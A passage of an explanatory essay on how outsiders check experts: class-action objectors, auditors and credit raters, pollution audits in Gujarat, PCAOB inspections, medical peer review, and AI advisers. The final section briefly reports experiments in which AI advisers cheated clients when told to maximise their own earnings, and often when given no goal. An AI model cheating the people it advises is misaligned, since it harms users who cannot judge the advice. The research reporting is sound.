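Those classes depend on objectors, members who tell the judge what is wrong with a settlement. The convenience store chain Wawa, for example, offered customers gift cards after a data breach. After objections, the parties agreed to send cards automatically to people who had used Wawa's app, and removed the expiry date. The agreement also let Wawa keep any part of the $3.2 million legal fee that the judge refused to award. The lawyer Theodore Frank then objected to this term, and the parties agreed that the money would go to members instead. An appeals court upheld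 the full fee in 2025 although few members had filed claims, according to Duane Morris' *Clear Sailing to $3.2 Million* (2025).

Frank also represented the objectors in the Google case, which suggests that this check relies heavily on a few specialists. Ballard Spahr (2019) reports that at most about one class member in 10,000 objected in the FTC's sample. Some objectors have their own conflict of interest, because they can threaten to delay a settlement unless the class lawyers pay them to drop their objections. Since 2018, Rule 23 has required a judge to approve such payments.

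Google's settlement gave class members no money. Google agreed to change its conduct, the lawyers received $18.6 million, and 21 non-profits shared about $42.6 million for work on privacy. The trial judge had reasoned that 25 cents each was too little to distribute. The objectors replied that only about 1.5 per cent of members would file a claim, which would leave nearly $17 for each claimant. After subtracting the lawyers' fee and up to $8.2 million in administrative costs, each claimant would receive about $9.50.

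The Ninth Circuit's *In re* (2026) decision upheld the settlement in August by two votes to one. The majority thought that work on privacy would benefit everyone, while cash for claimants would leave out 98.5 per cent of the class. The dissenting judge would have allowed payments to outsiders only if the money couldn't reach class members. Frank plans to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, according to the Daily Journal's *Google privacy settlement objector plans Supreme Court appeal* (2026).

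The objectors' estimate is realistic, given how few people file claims. Some class members may well prefer better privacy to the chance of $9.50, but a lawyer whose fee is the same either way has little reason to find out which they prefer.

### Does it matter if members get little?

In *The Conservative Case for Class Actions* (2019), Fitzpatrick argues that the main purpose of class actions is to deter wrongdoing. A company that wrongly takes 25 cents from each of 247.7 million people gains about $62 million, and none of them will sue alone for 25 cents. If a class action makes the company pay out what it took, cheating stops being profitable, whoever receives the money. Fitzpatrick has even argued that when individual losses are tiny, lawyers should in principle receive the entire award, because this gives them the strongest reason to bring such cases.

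This is a good answer to people who object only that members receive small cheques. It doesn't excuse settlements in which lawyers trade the members' claims for higher fees, because such settlements also reduce what the defendant pays. In the earlier example, the company paid $25 million instead of $30 million, so it had less reason to behave better next time. Deterrence also requires guilty companies to pay much more than innocent ones, and it's doubtful that they do if innocent companies settle to avoid the cost of a trial.

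## Why did auditors and credit rating agencies fail, and what repairs them?

Auditors and credit rating agencies failed investors largely because the companies they judged chose and paid them. The rating agencies also badly misjudged house prices, and nobody can say exactly how much damage each cause did. The best evidence about repairs comes from India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that pollution auditors there became far more truthful once factories stopped hiring them and someone repeated a sample of their measurements.

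An auditor checks a company's accounts, and a rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay. Both are gatekeepers, professionals whose approval outsiders rely on. The company being audited pays the auditor, and investors who rely on the audit rarely meet him, whereas a patient usually chooses her own doctor.

### The gatekeeper's bargain

Investors trust auditors and other gatekeepers because they have reputations to lose. In *Understanding Enron*, Coffee calls these professionals "reputational intermediaries", who stake their reputations on information that investors can't easily check. In a 2002 interview with Multinational Monitor, he said that a typical audit firm 20 or 30 years earlier might have had 1,000 clients, each paying 1 per cent or less of its revenue. It would have been irrational for such a firm to risk its reputation to please one client.

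Suppose an auditor who refuses to approve false accounts will lose a client worth $5 million in future profits, while a scandal would cost the firm $1 billion. Approving the accounts pays only if the chance of a scandal is below 0.5 per cent. If the firm also sells the client consulting, the client may be worth $50 million. If a change in the law also cuts the cost of a scandal to $500 million, approving the accounts pays whenever the chance of a scandal is below 10 per cent.

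Coffee argued that during the 1990s auditors' legal risk fell while their incentive to please managers grew. A Supreme Court decision stopped investors from suing auditors for aiding a client's fraud. A 1995 law made fraud suits harder to start and usually limited an auditor's liability to a share of the damages, which Coffee estimated at 10 to 20 per cent on average. Meanwhile, audit firms had begun to use audits to meet senior managers and sell them software and advice.

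A company can also shop for a favourable opinion by asking several rating agencies what grade they would give and hiring the most generous one. This inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency is equally likely to rate a bond one grade too high, correctly or one grade too low. A company that asks three agencies and publishes the highest rating gets an inflated one 70 per cent of the time (19 out of 27). Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in 2009 that complicated securities make this worse, because honest agencies disagree more about them.

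### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trading company, kept debts off its books by placing them in partnerships that it treated as independent. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts for years. About a month before Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, Andersen withdrew its approval of three years of earnings. By early 2002, Andersen had admitted only one error, which was missing a partnership whose supposedly independent investor had a guarantee from Enron.

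Coffee recalled that Andersen earned about $27 million from auditing Enron in its last year and $28 million from consulting for it. The figures usually quoted from Enron's own filing are $25 million and $27 million. The audit fee was unlikely to grow much, but Coffee thought Andersen might have hoped for $100 million a year or more from consulting.

These fees don't fit the simple version of the theory very well. Enron supplied only about 0.6 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion, a share within the range that Coffee considered safe. The conflict was probably worse inside the firm. Enron was vital to the Houston partners, but the reputation they risked belonged to some 85,000 people worldwide.

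A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, long after the clients had left. A gatekeeper that loses its reputation can therefore lose its whole business, but that threat didn't protect Enron's shareholders.

Coffee saw Enron as one case of a wider decline. The number of companies that corrected their published earnings rose from 158 in 1998 to 233 in 2000, and he thought conflicts of interest were the simplest explanation. The spread of share options among managers could also explain the rise, because options gave them a stronger reason to inflate profits. Early evidence on consulting fees was mixed. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson (2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought more consulting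 from their auditors. But Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002) found that auditors with large consulting fees were no less likely to warn that a troubled client might fail.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. It banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and moved the power to hire and fire auditors from managers to a committee of independent directors. The partner in charge of an audit must now hand over to a colleague after five years. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and punish audit firms, which had previously regulated themselves.

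Three former SEC chairmen wanted companies to change their audit firm at regular intervals, as Duflo and colleagues recount, but Congress left this out of the Act. The Act removed much of the consulting conflict but still let companies choose and pay their own auditors.

### Triple-A mortgages

Before 2008, banks bought thousands of mortgages at a time and sold investors claims on the repayments, divided into slices. The bottom slice took the first losses, so the top slice could look very safe even if many borrowers were risky. Banks then pooled slices from many deals and divided them again, creating collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. Few buyers could examine the underlying loans, and many relied on credit agencies' ratings.

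From 2000 to 2007, the rating agency Moody's gave its top grade, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities, according to Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Only six private-sector American companies had that grade in early 2010. Of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A in 2006, Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent, and it cut 73 per cent to junk, the grades for risky debt.

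Moody's had a lot to lose by being strict. The Commission found that Moody's revenue from rating mortgage securities and other structured products rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, or 44 per cent of the company's total. A fairly small number of banks arranged most of the deals. Unlike Coffee's auditor with 1,000 small clients, an agency that offended one of these banks could lose a whole stream of business.

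### Does it matter who pays for a rating?

Rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. Now the borrower chooses and pays the agency, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974, so for a few years borrowers paid Moody's and investors paid Standard & Poor's to rate the same bonds.

In a 2012 study, John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared Standard & Poor's ratings with those of Moody's, which had started charging borrowers earlier. While investors were still paying Standard & Poor's, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. After it started charging borrowers, its ratings rose to match. They rose only for bonds where the agency had more reason to please the borrower, because it expected a higher fee or the borrower's credit was weaker. A general change in the economy is unlikely to explain the rise, since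 it would have affected both agencies. The comparison can't show which ratings were more accurate.

Later evidence supports the same conclusion. Duflo and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia that compared ratings from an agency paid by borrowers with ratings from one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

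In a 2011 study, John Griffin and Dragon Tang compared two teams at the same credit rating agency. The team that monitored CDOs after the sale judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with the banks and set the ratings. The difference between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Because both teams worked for the same agency, a lack of expertise can't easily explain the gap in accuracy.

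### Or were the models simply wrong?

A rating agency with no conflict of interest could still have badly misjudged mortgages. Suppose a security contains 100 mortgages, each with a 10 per cent chance of default, and its top slice loses money only if more than 25 borrowers default. If borrowers default independently, the chance of the top slice losing money is below one in 200,000.

Now suppose house prices have a one in ten chance of falling nationwide. If they fall, 37 per cent of borrowers will default, compared with 7 per cent otherwise. Each mortgage still has a 10 per cent chance of default, but the top slice now loses money about one time in ten. An analyst who had only seen house prices rise could easily leave out the possibility of a national fall and sincerely call the slice safe.

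Moody's model put little weight on a sharp national fall in house prices, according to the Commission, and many people who should have known better were also optimistic. Some of the banks that created mortgage securities kept billions of dollars' worth of the top slices and lost heavily on them. Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong (2014) examined the home purchases of 400 managers who worked with such securities. These managers didn't sell their own homes before the crash, and some bought bigger ones. Like the Canadian financial advisers who bought the expensive funds they recommended, they seem to have believed in what they were selling.

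Error clearly explains much of the rating agencies' failure, but not all of it. In a 2012 study of 916 CDOs, Griffin and Tang found that a leading agency often approved larger triple-A slices than its own model supported. The adjustments were biggest where the model supported the smallest slices, and the CDOs with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. Flaws in the model can't explain why analysts kept departing from it in the direction that suited the banks.

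Money may also explain why the rating models stayed bad. The Commission found that Moody's had rated nearly 19,000 securities backed by subprime mortgages, which go to borrowers with poor credit, before it built a model specifically for them in late 2006. A better model would have cost money to build and might have driven away customers. Moody's therefore had a financial reason to avoid a proper diagnosis, while the experts in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's economic model only lacked a financial reason to do one.

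### Issuer-pays survived

In 2010 the US Senate voted to have an independent board assign an agency to each new structured security, so that banks could no longer choose. The final Dodd-Frank Act required only a study of the idea, and the SEC never put it into practice. Borrowers still choose and pay the agency for most ratings. The Act also created an office at the SEC to examine rating agencies every year, and required regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. Standard & Poor's paid about $1.4 billion in 2015 to settle government claims over its ratings before the crisis, and Moody's paid $864 million in 2017.

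Concern has since moved to private credit, or loans to companies from investment funds and other nonbank lenders. Many of these loans have a private rating that only the investors and their regulators see. American insurers held 8,152 privately rated securities in 2023, up from 2,850 in 2019, according to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. When the association's analysts graded some privately rated securities themselves, their grades averaged between two and three steps lower than the agencies'.

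Having investors pay for ratings wouldn't solve this problem. An insurer has to hold less capital against a highly rated loan, so it may want a generous rating as much as the borrower does. The policyholder needs an honest rating but has probably never heard of the loan. Since January 2026, analysts at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners have been able to challenge a rating they consider at least three steps too high.

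### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year to measure pollutants in the water and air. The factory used to choose and pay the auditor. Auditors needed recertification every two years and could lose their licence for a false report. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000. At that price, some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

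Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment that covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors got a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeats are called back-checks.
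- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of these plants, without warning the auditors.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Auditors mostly reported pollution slightly below the limit and rarely far below it, presumably to avoid attention. The table shows how many readings for airborne particles fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

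| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent across all pollutants, though some false reports about airborne particles remained. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms also reported more violations at their plants in the new system than at their plants in the old one, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting more honest auditors.

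Factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at the plants in the new system. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This makes sense given that the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent where a plant was less than 50 per cent over.

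The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on honesty. A few plants in the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the most extreme values lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real, such as those plants' history of violations. They estimate benefits of about $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300, but call these figures tentative.

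### Which part of the reform worked?

The effects of the individual reforms can't be separated in this experiment, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The pollution that auditors reported at these plants jumped at the start of the second year, exactly when accuracy began to affect their pay, which hints that the pay incentive mattered. Auditors also became more accurate at plants in the old system after a surprise back-check there, which suggests that the risk of exposure mattered too.

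The parts probably depend on each other. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors whose readings were back-checked would still gain business from a reputation for leniency. If auditors were paid more but nobody checked them, they could keep the money and invent readings as before. Auditors assigned at random but paid the old price could not have afforded to take the measurements.

Gujarat adopted random assignment and double-checking in January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study. Duflo and colleagues warned that the benefits might not last because auditors and back-checkers could eventually start to collude, which a two-year experiment would be unlikely to reveal.

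Back-checks suit pollution because a second technician can take the same reading at the same pipe a few days later. A credit rating is harder to check because it is a forecast, and the main evidence about it is whether the borrower repays, perhaps ten years later. Repeating a large company's audit would be possible but very expensive, since a new auditor must first learn how the business works. For this reason, Duflo and colleagues suggested assigning financial auditors for several years at a time. They knew of no audit market where the audited party didn't directly hire its auditor. AI laboratories likewise decide which outside evaluators to let in.

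### Who checks the checker?

The PCAOB's inspectors examine parts of an auditor's work and check whether the firm gathered enough evidence for its opinion. They inspect firms with at least 100 listed clients every year, and smaller firms at least every three years. A serious deficiency means the auditor signed without enough evidence, though the accounts may still have been right.

Inspections seem to improve audits. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. Some faced American inspections, while others did not because their governments refused to let the inspectors in. Auditors who faced inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls.

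In August 2026 the PCAOB published very good inspection results for the Big Four, which audit about 80 per cent of the American stock market by value. The table shows the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies, as reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
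| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| **Big Four together** | **26%** | **20%** | **8%** |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, so these rates don't apply to audits in general. The rates also depend on which audits the inspectors pick each year. But chance is a poor explanation for the latest fall, from 20 to 8 per cent. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) puts the odds of a random drop that large at about 1 in 14,000.

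The hopeful reading is that the firms got better. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The improvement began under the previous board, and Ho and Flook note that preliminary findings had already pointed to further progress in 2025. Inspectors have also continued to find many faults elsewhere, including in 66 per cent of the brokerage audits they inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

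The sceptical reading is that the regulator became more lenient with the most powerful firms. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and made it cut staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog calculates that the deficiency rate would have been 14 to 17 per cent if the earlier trend had continued. It also notes that all four reports had the same date in 2025, but in 2026 their dates ranged from 21 May to 22 July. Firms can challenge a draft before publication, so the delays could mean that some of them persuaded the board to remove findings, though the post admits that this is speculation.

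The new PCAOB board could have removed findings from the inspection reports, but it couldn't have directed the original inspections. Those took place in 2025, and the new chair, a retired EY auditor according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*, took office in February 2026. Inspectors may still have become more cautious in 2025, when Congress was considering a bill to abolish the PCAOB.

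The budget cuts also came too late to explain much. The PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget* puts the budget at $362.1 million, 9.4 per cent less than in 2025, with staff falling from 864 to 817. The PCAOB maintains that this is enough to continue inspections at recent levels. The 2027 budget is lower again, at $350 million, and still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

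The rates were already dropping, so part of the fall is probably real improvement. The public can't tell how much, because the law keeps draft reports and firms' challenges secret. Investors who can't judge an auditor rely on the inspector, whose work they can't judge either. The directors who hire the auditor could ask to see what changed between the draft and the final report, as CLS Blue Sky Blog recommends, and Congress could demand the same.

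Some outside checks on auditors may soon disappear. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the PCAOB has proposed dropping a 2024 rule requiring the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported in August that the PCAOB also planned to close its office for investors' interests.

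Umesh reports that the PCAOB will also concentrate its enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. This is a sensible way to use a smaller budget, but it leaves out most careless auditing. An auditor who skips the work at an honest company causes no visible loss, and may keep doing so until a client turns out to be hiding debts.

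## When does checking by equally expert colleagues work?

Colleagues can check an expert if they have comparable skill, see the evidence, don't depend on the person they are checking and have a reason to speak up. Professions can nearly always supply the skill, so when the check fails, one of the other conditions is usually missing. Even when all four conditions are met, colleagues can miss a mistake that the whole profession makes.

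Most protections for clients ultimately depend on a colleague's judgement. Licensing boards, hospital committees and courts ask doctors about other doctors' work.

### Eight experts on one boy

In January 1984 Patrick Bolitho, a two-year-old with croup, had two attacks of severe breathing difficulty in a London hospital. A nurse telephoned the senior children's doctor both times, but no doctor came. Soon afterwards his breathing failed and his heart stopped, which left him with severe brain damage, and his family sued.

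The hospital's side admitted that a doctor should have come. But the senior doctor said that even if she had come, she wouldn't have put a tube into the patient's windpipe. Both sides agreed that only the tube would have saved him, so the case depended on whether a competent doctor could have decided against using it.

The judge couldn't work that out himself, so he heard eight medical experts. Five said any competent doctor would have used the tube, and three said it would have been inappropriate. The judge found the leading expert on each side impressive, and the family lost. In 1997 the House of Lords upheld the result. The law lords said judges may reject an expert opinion that has no logical basis, but should seldom do so when a competent expert sincerely holds it. A doctor can therefore win with only a respectable minority of colleagues on his side.

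Lawyers check each other too. An opposing lawyer has the training to spot a bad argument, can usually demand the documents, and earns her fee by exposing the other side's mistakes. But she works for her own client, so if her opponent overlooks a strong argument, she will keep quiet about it. Opposing lawyers protect a court from false claims much better than they protect a client from his own lawyer. They offer no protection when both sides want the same settlement, as in many class actions.

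### How often do second opinions change anything?

A second opinion comes from an independent doctor in the same field. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, a review of earlier studies, gives these results:

| Patients | Second opinion compared with the first |
|---|---|
| National programme for general medical concerns | Diagnosis confirmed in 57%, clarified in 17%, changed in 15% |
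| Eye hospital | Agreed about surgery in 68% |
| Cancer surgery | Same advice in 68%, minor difference in 16%, major difference in 16% |
| Lung cancer | Different treatment advice in 37% |

Between 2 and 60 per cent of second opinions across many specialties led to a new diagnosis, but only about 10 per cent did in general internal medicine, according to *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine*. Patients mostly ask for a second opinion when the first doctor can't explain their symptoms or the treatment isn't working, so doctors probably disagree less about ordinary patients. When two doctors do disagree, the second isn't necessarily right.

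A randomised trial by Fernando Althabe and colleagues (2004) gives better evidence on whether second opinions prevent operations. In half of 34 Latin American hospitals, doctors had to consult a colleague before any caesarean that wasn't an emergency. The caesarean rate fell by about 7 per cent relative to the other hospitals, with no measurable harm to mothers or babies. The benefit was small, perhaps because the colleague worked in the same hospital and shared its habits. Among the Zurich dentists, the mere prospect of a second opinion had no significant effect.

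### Thirty reviewers and 319 case summaries

Hospitals also ask doctors to read a colleague's records and decide whether the care harmed the patient. *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* (Forster, Taljaard and colleagues, 2012) measured how far such reviewers agree. Thirty American and Canadian doctors read the same 319 case summaries of patients who had developed problems after leaving hospital, and judged whether medical care had caused the problems.

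The most lenient reviewer blamed the care in 7 per cent of cases and the strictest in 68 per cent. All 30 reviewers never blamed the care in the same case. Agreement between a typical pair was 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers' experience and attitudes to patient safety didn't explain the differences. Agreement was 0.39 among German doctors who reviewed colleagues' reports on people's fitness for work, according to *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*.

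Combining reviewers helps a lot. Forster and colleagues estimated that care was really to blame in about 48 per cent of cases. The average reviewer recognised 64 per cent of these and wrongly blamed the care in 17 per cent of the others. If one reviewer blames the care, the chance that he is right is

0.48 × 0.64 / (0.48 × 0.64 + 0.52 × 0.17),

or about 78 per cent. If two reviewers both blame it, the chance rises to 93 per cent, and with three it reaches 98 per cent. I wouldn't want a hospital to end a surgeon's career on one colleague's reading of the records, but three who agree are strong evidence, as long as they make their mistakes independently.

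### Medicare's auditors

Reviewers don't always need to be as expert as the doctors they check. In 2011 Medicare, the American public insurer, told private audit firms to look for hospital stays that patients hadn't needed. An algorithm picked out suspicious claims, and then a reviewer at the firm, typically a nurse or a specialist in billing codes, read the records. The reviewers found no error 57 per cent of the time. When they found an unnecessary stay, Medicare took back the payment and the firm earned 9 to 12.5 per cent of it.

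Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, compared neighbouring hospitals that had different audit firms, some much more aggressive than others. When firms audited one more stay in every hundred, admissions fell by about 2 per cent. Each dollar Medicare spent on audits saved it $24 to $29. In the main estimate, 89 per cent of the savings came from stays hospitals no longer billed for, and 11 per cent from money Medicare took back.

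Hospitals spent $178 to $218 on administration for every $1,000 that the audits saved Medicare, or about $5 for each dollar spent on auditing. Most of this spending was a one-off rise in 2011. Many hospitals bought software that checks whether a stay meets the insurer's rules.

To find out whether patients suffered, Shi used a 2013 rule that stopped auditors from questioning stays that spanned two midnights. Patients who reached the emergency department just after midnight were less likely to stay that long than those who arrived just before, so admitting them was riskier for the hospital. In Florida, moderately ill patients who arrived after midnight became up to 25 per cent less likely to be admitted, but no more likely to return to hospital within 30 days. However, hospitals kept more of these patients "under observation", which Medicare treats as outpatient care, and sent no more of them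 home, so some of the change was in how hospitals classified patients.

The auditors could see the records, didn't work with the doctors and made money by finding faults. The profit motive is also a weakness, because it rewards a firm for disputing reasonable hospital stays. After hospitals complained, Medicare paused the programme in 2014 and offered to return part of the money to hospitals that dropped their appeals.

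### Ian Paterson

Ian Paterson, a breast surgeon in the English Midlands, left tissue behind in operations that were supposed to remove the whole breast, which raised the risk that cancer would return. He also operated on private patients who didn't need surgery, after inventing or exaggerating their risk of a tumour, according to ITV News' *NHS doctor raised concerns about surgeon Ian Paterson* (2024).

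Paterson's colleagues in the National Health Service (NHS) noticed the incomplete operations. Andrew Stockdale, a cancer doctor from another NHS trust, saw women whose chests weren't flat after a supposed mastectomy. He raised concerns in 2003, and an audit of 100 patients supported him. Paterson's trust commissioned a report, but managers ignored its recommendations about his surgery. The *Kennedy Review* (2013) recounts that a national peer review in 2005 nevertheless described a harmonious team providing good care. Ian Kennedy thought the peer review had probably lacked rigour.

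In 2007 a newly appointed surgeon and two cancer doctors complained again, and that December six colleagues wrote to the trust's chief executive. The trust told Paterson to stop the incomplete operations but let him continue as a surgeon. In 2008 it invited an outside surgeon to watch him operate, but managers treated the earlier reports as confidential and didn't tell the surgeon about them. The outside surgeon criticised Paterson's technique anyway, and later found that little had happened as a result.

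A new chief executive, Mark Newbold, stopped Paterson. One of the cancer doctors approached Newbold in the hospital car park, and around the same time Newbold met patients who had never had the follow-up they needed. The trust suspended Paterson in May 2011, about eight years after Stockdale first complained. A jury convicted Paterson in 2017 of wounding ten patients, and he is serving a 20-year sentence.

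Paterson's colleagues had good reasons to keep quiet. The Paterson Inquiry's *Report of the Independent Inquiry into the Issues raised by Paterson* (2020) describes a group of pathologists who lost Paterson's private work after one of them signed the 2007 letter. About a dozen NHS staff knew that others had complained, and some of them thought this meant they didn't need to. Some cancer doctors compensated for the bad surgery by sending women back for another operation or changing their later treatment, which helped those patients but left Paterson free to keep operating on others.

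The unnecessary operations were harder to notice, because a colleague would have had to compare a patient's scan with what Paterson told the patient. Witnesses told the Paterson Inquiry that the meetings at his main private hospital where specialists were supposed to discuss each case often consisted of Paterson and his nurse, though he denied this. Staff who complained about him in the NHS didn't complain at the private hospitals. But according to Verita, a consultancy that reviewed the private hospitals' response, the trust's chief executive told the director of the main private hospital in December 2007 about the incomplete mastectomies.

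Independent experts have since reviewed the records for inquests into the deaths of 62 of Paterson's patients. They told the coroner it was highly probable that inappropriate surgery had shortened the life of one patient, Mrs Currall, The Independent reports. In another case, an expert called the care excellent and said a different surgeon had probably operated, according to BBC News' *Patient not operated on by Paterson, inquest finds*. These experts had the records and no ties to Paterson, and a coroner questioned them, but they reviewed Mrs Currall's case more than 20 years after her operation.

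The inquiry's chairman warned that it was "wishful thinking" to suppose this couldn't happen again. In September 2026 another NHS trust, in County Durham, admitted that 20 women had had unnecessary mastectomies, according to IBTimes UK's *NHS Trust Admits 20 Women Had Unnecessary Mastectomies After Breast Cancer Failures* (2026).

### Farid Fata

Farid Fata owned a cancer practice with seven clinics around Detroit. He gave 553 patients infusions or injections they didn't need, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Detroit Area Doctor Sentenced to 45 Years in Prison* (2015). Some were healthy, but he had told them they had cancer. The BMJ's *Detroit oncologist who falsely diagnosed cancer and treated hundreds* puts his income from unnecessary work at $17.6 million.

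In 2010 Angela Swantek, a cancer nurse, went to one of his clinics for a job interview and saw staff giving chemotherapy incorrectly. She left and complained to the state. The following year, state officials told her they had found no violation.

In July 2013 a patient named Monica Flagg broke her leg hours after her first chemotherapy session. Soe Maunglay, another cancer doctor at Fata's practice, saw her in hospital, read her records and found no evidence of cancer. He told her so and alerted the practice manager, George Karadsheh, who went to the authorities. Federal agents arrested Fata that August.

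Maunglay always had the skill to catch Fata, but he had no reason to examine Flagg's records until her accident. By then he had already decided to leave the practice, so he had less to lose by speaking up.

### How many doctors report a bad colleague?

We can't tell from the cases of Paterson and Fata how often colleagues fail, because nobody holds an inquiry when a colleague stops a bad doctor early. Catherine DesRoches and colleagues (2010) surveyed 1,891 American doctors. In the previous three years, about 17 per cent had personally known of a colleague who was incompetent or impaired, for example by alcohol. Two thirds of these doctors had reported the colleague. The most common reason for not reporting was a belief that somebody else was dealing with it, followed by a belief that nothing would happen as a result and fear of retribution.

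The true share of doctors who stay silent may be higher, because some may not admit it and those who avoid looking closely at a colleague's work never learn there is anything to report.

Some reports are malicious, too, and a rival is no more independent as a reviewer than a friend is. *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting* surveyed about 120 doctors, some of whom described hospital review as a way to punish enemies while sparing doctors who brought in a lot of money. Doctors with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, so the survey is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

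### When the whole profession is wrong

Forster and colleagues had no separate record of which patients the care had harmed, so they estimated each reviewer's accuracy from the pattern of agreement, assuming that reviewers make mistakes independently. If all 30 doctors had learned the same false belief, their shared mistakes would have looked like correct answers.

Shared mistakes also make agreement less informative. Suppose each reviewer still wrongly blames the care in 17 per cent of harmless cases, but a common belief misleads all of them in 5 per cent of harmless cases. If three reviewers all blame the care, the chance that they are right then falls from 98 to about 82 per cent. A fourth reviewer with the same training wouldn't correct the shared mistakes.

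Heart doctors made such a mistake in the 1980s. Heart attack survivors with many extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors often prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. A patient who asked for a second opinion would probably have heard the same advice. His heart tracing would have looked better on the drug, and if he died, his doctor would naturally have blamed the heart disease.

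The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the drugs on patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs had already been shown to suppress. Debra Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of two of the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. A doctor with a few dozen such patients could hardly have noticed the difference, because some of them would have died anyway. The researchers found it by assigning patients at random to a drug or a placebo and comparing the number of deaths.

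## How do AI advisers behave when users cannot judge the advice?

In market experiments, AI advisers have mostly behaved as their instructions implied. They cheated clients when researchers told them to maximise their own earnings. They usually also cheated when given no goal, but rarely when told to care about the client's earnings too. Outside the laboratory, a company chooses an AI adviser's training and instructions, and users see little of either.

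### Better than doctors at hard cases

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reported results for a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. In simulated consultations, the system could ask for more information, order tests and revise its diagnosis as results came in. The test used 304 complex cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, plus a second group closer to what an emergency department usually sees.

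Microsoft's AI diagnostic system got 83 per cent of the complex cases right, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians got 36 per cent right with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without them. On the emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that the physicians were generalists, who in practice would send many of the hardest cases to a specialist. Microsoft didn't test teams of specialists. The emergency cases are probably a fairer comparison, and the system still had a large lead on them. The simulation couldn't show whether real patients would do better, but Microsoft plans a study with patients at a Boston hospital.

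Microsoft could score the answers because every case had a known diagnosis, which a patient at home doesn't have. The system also had no incentive in the test to give a wrong answer. A system that diagnoses this well could still steer patients towards its owner's clinics, so its accuracy is weak evidence that it would put patients' interests first.

### GPT-5.1 plays the expert

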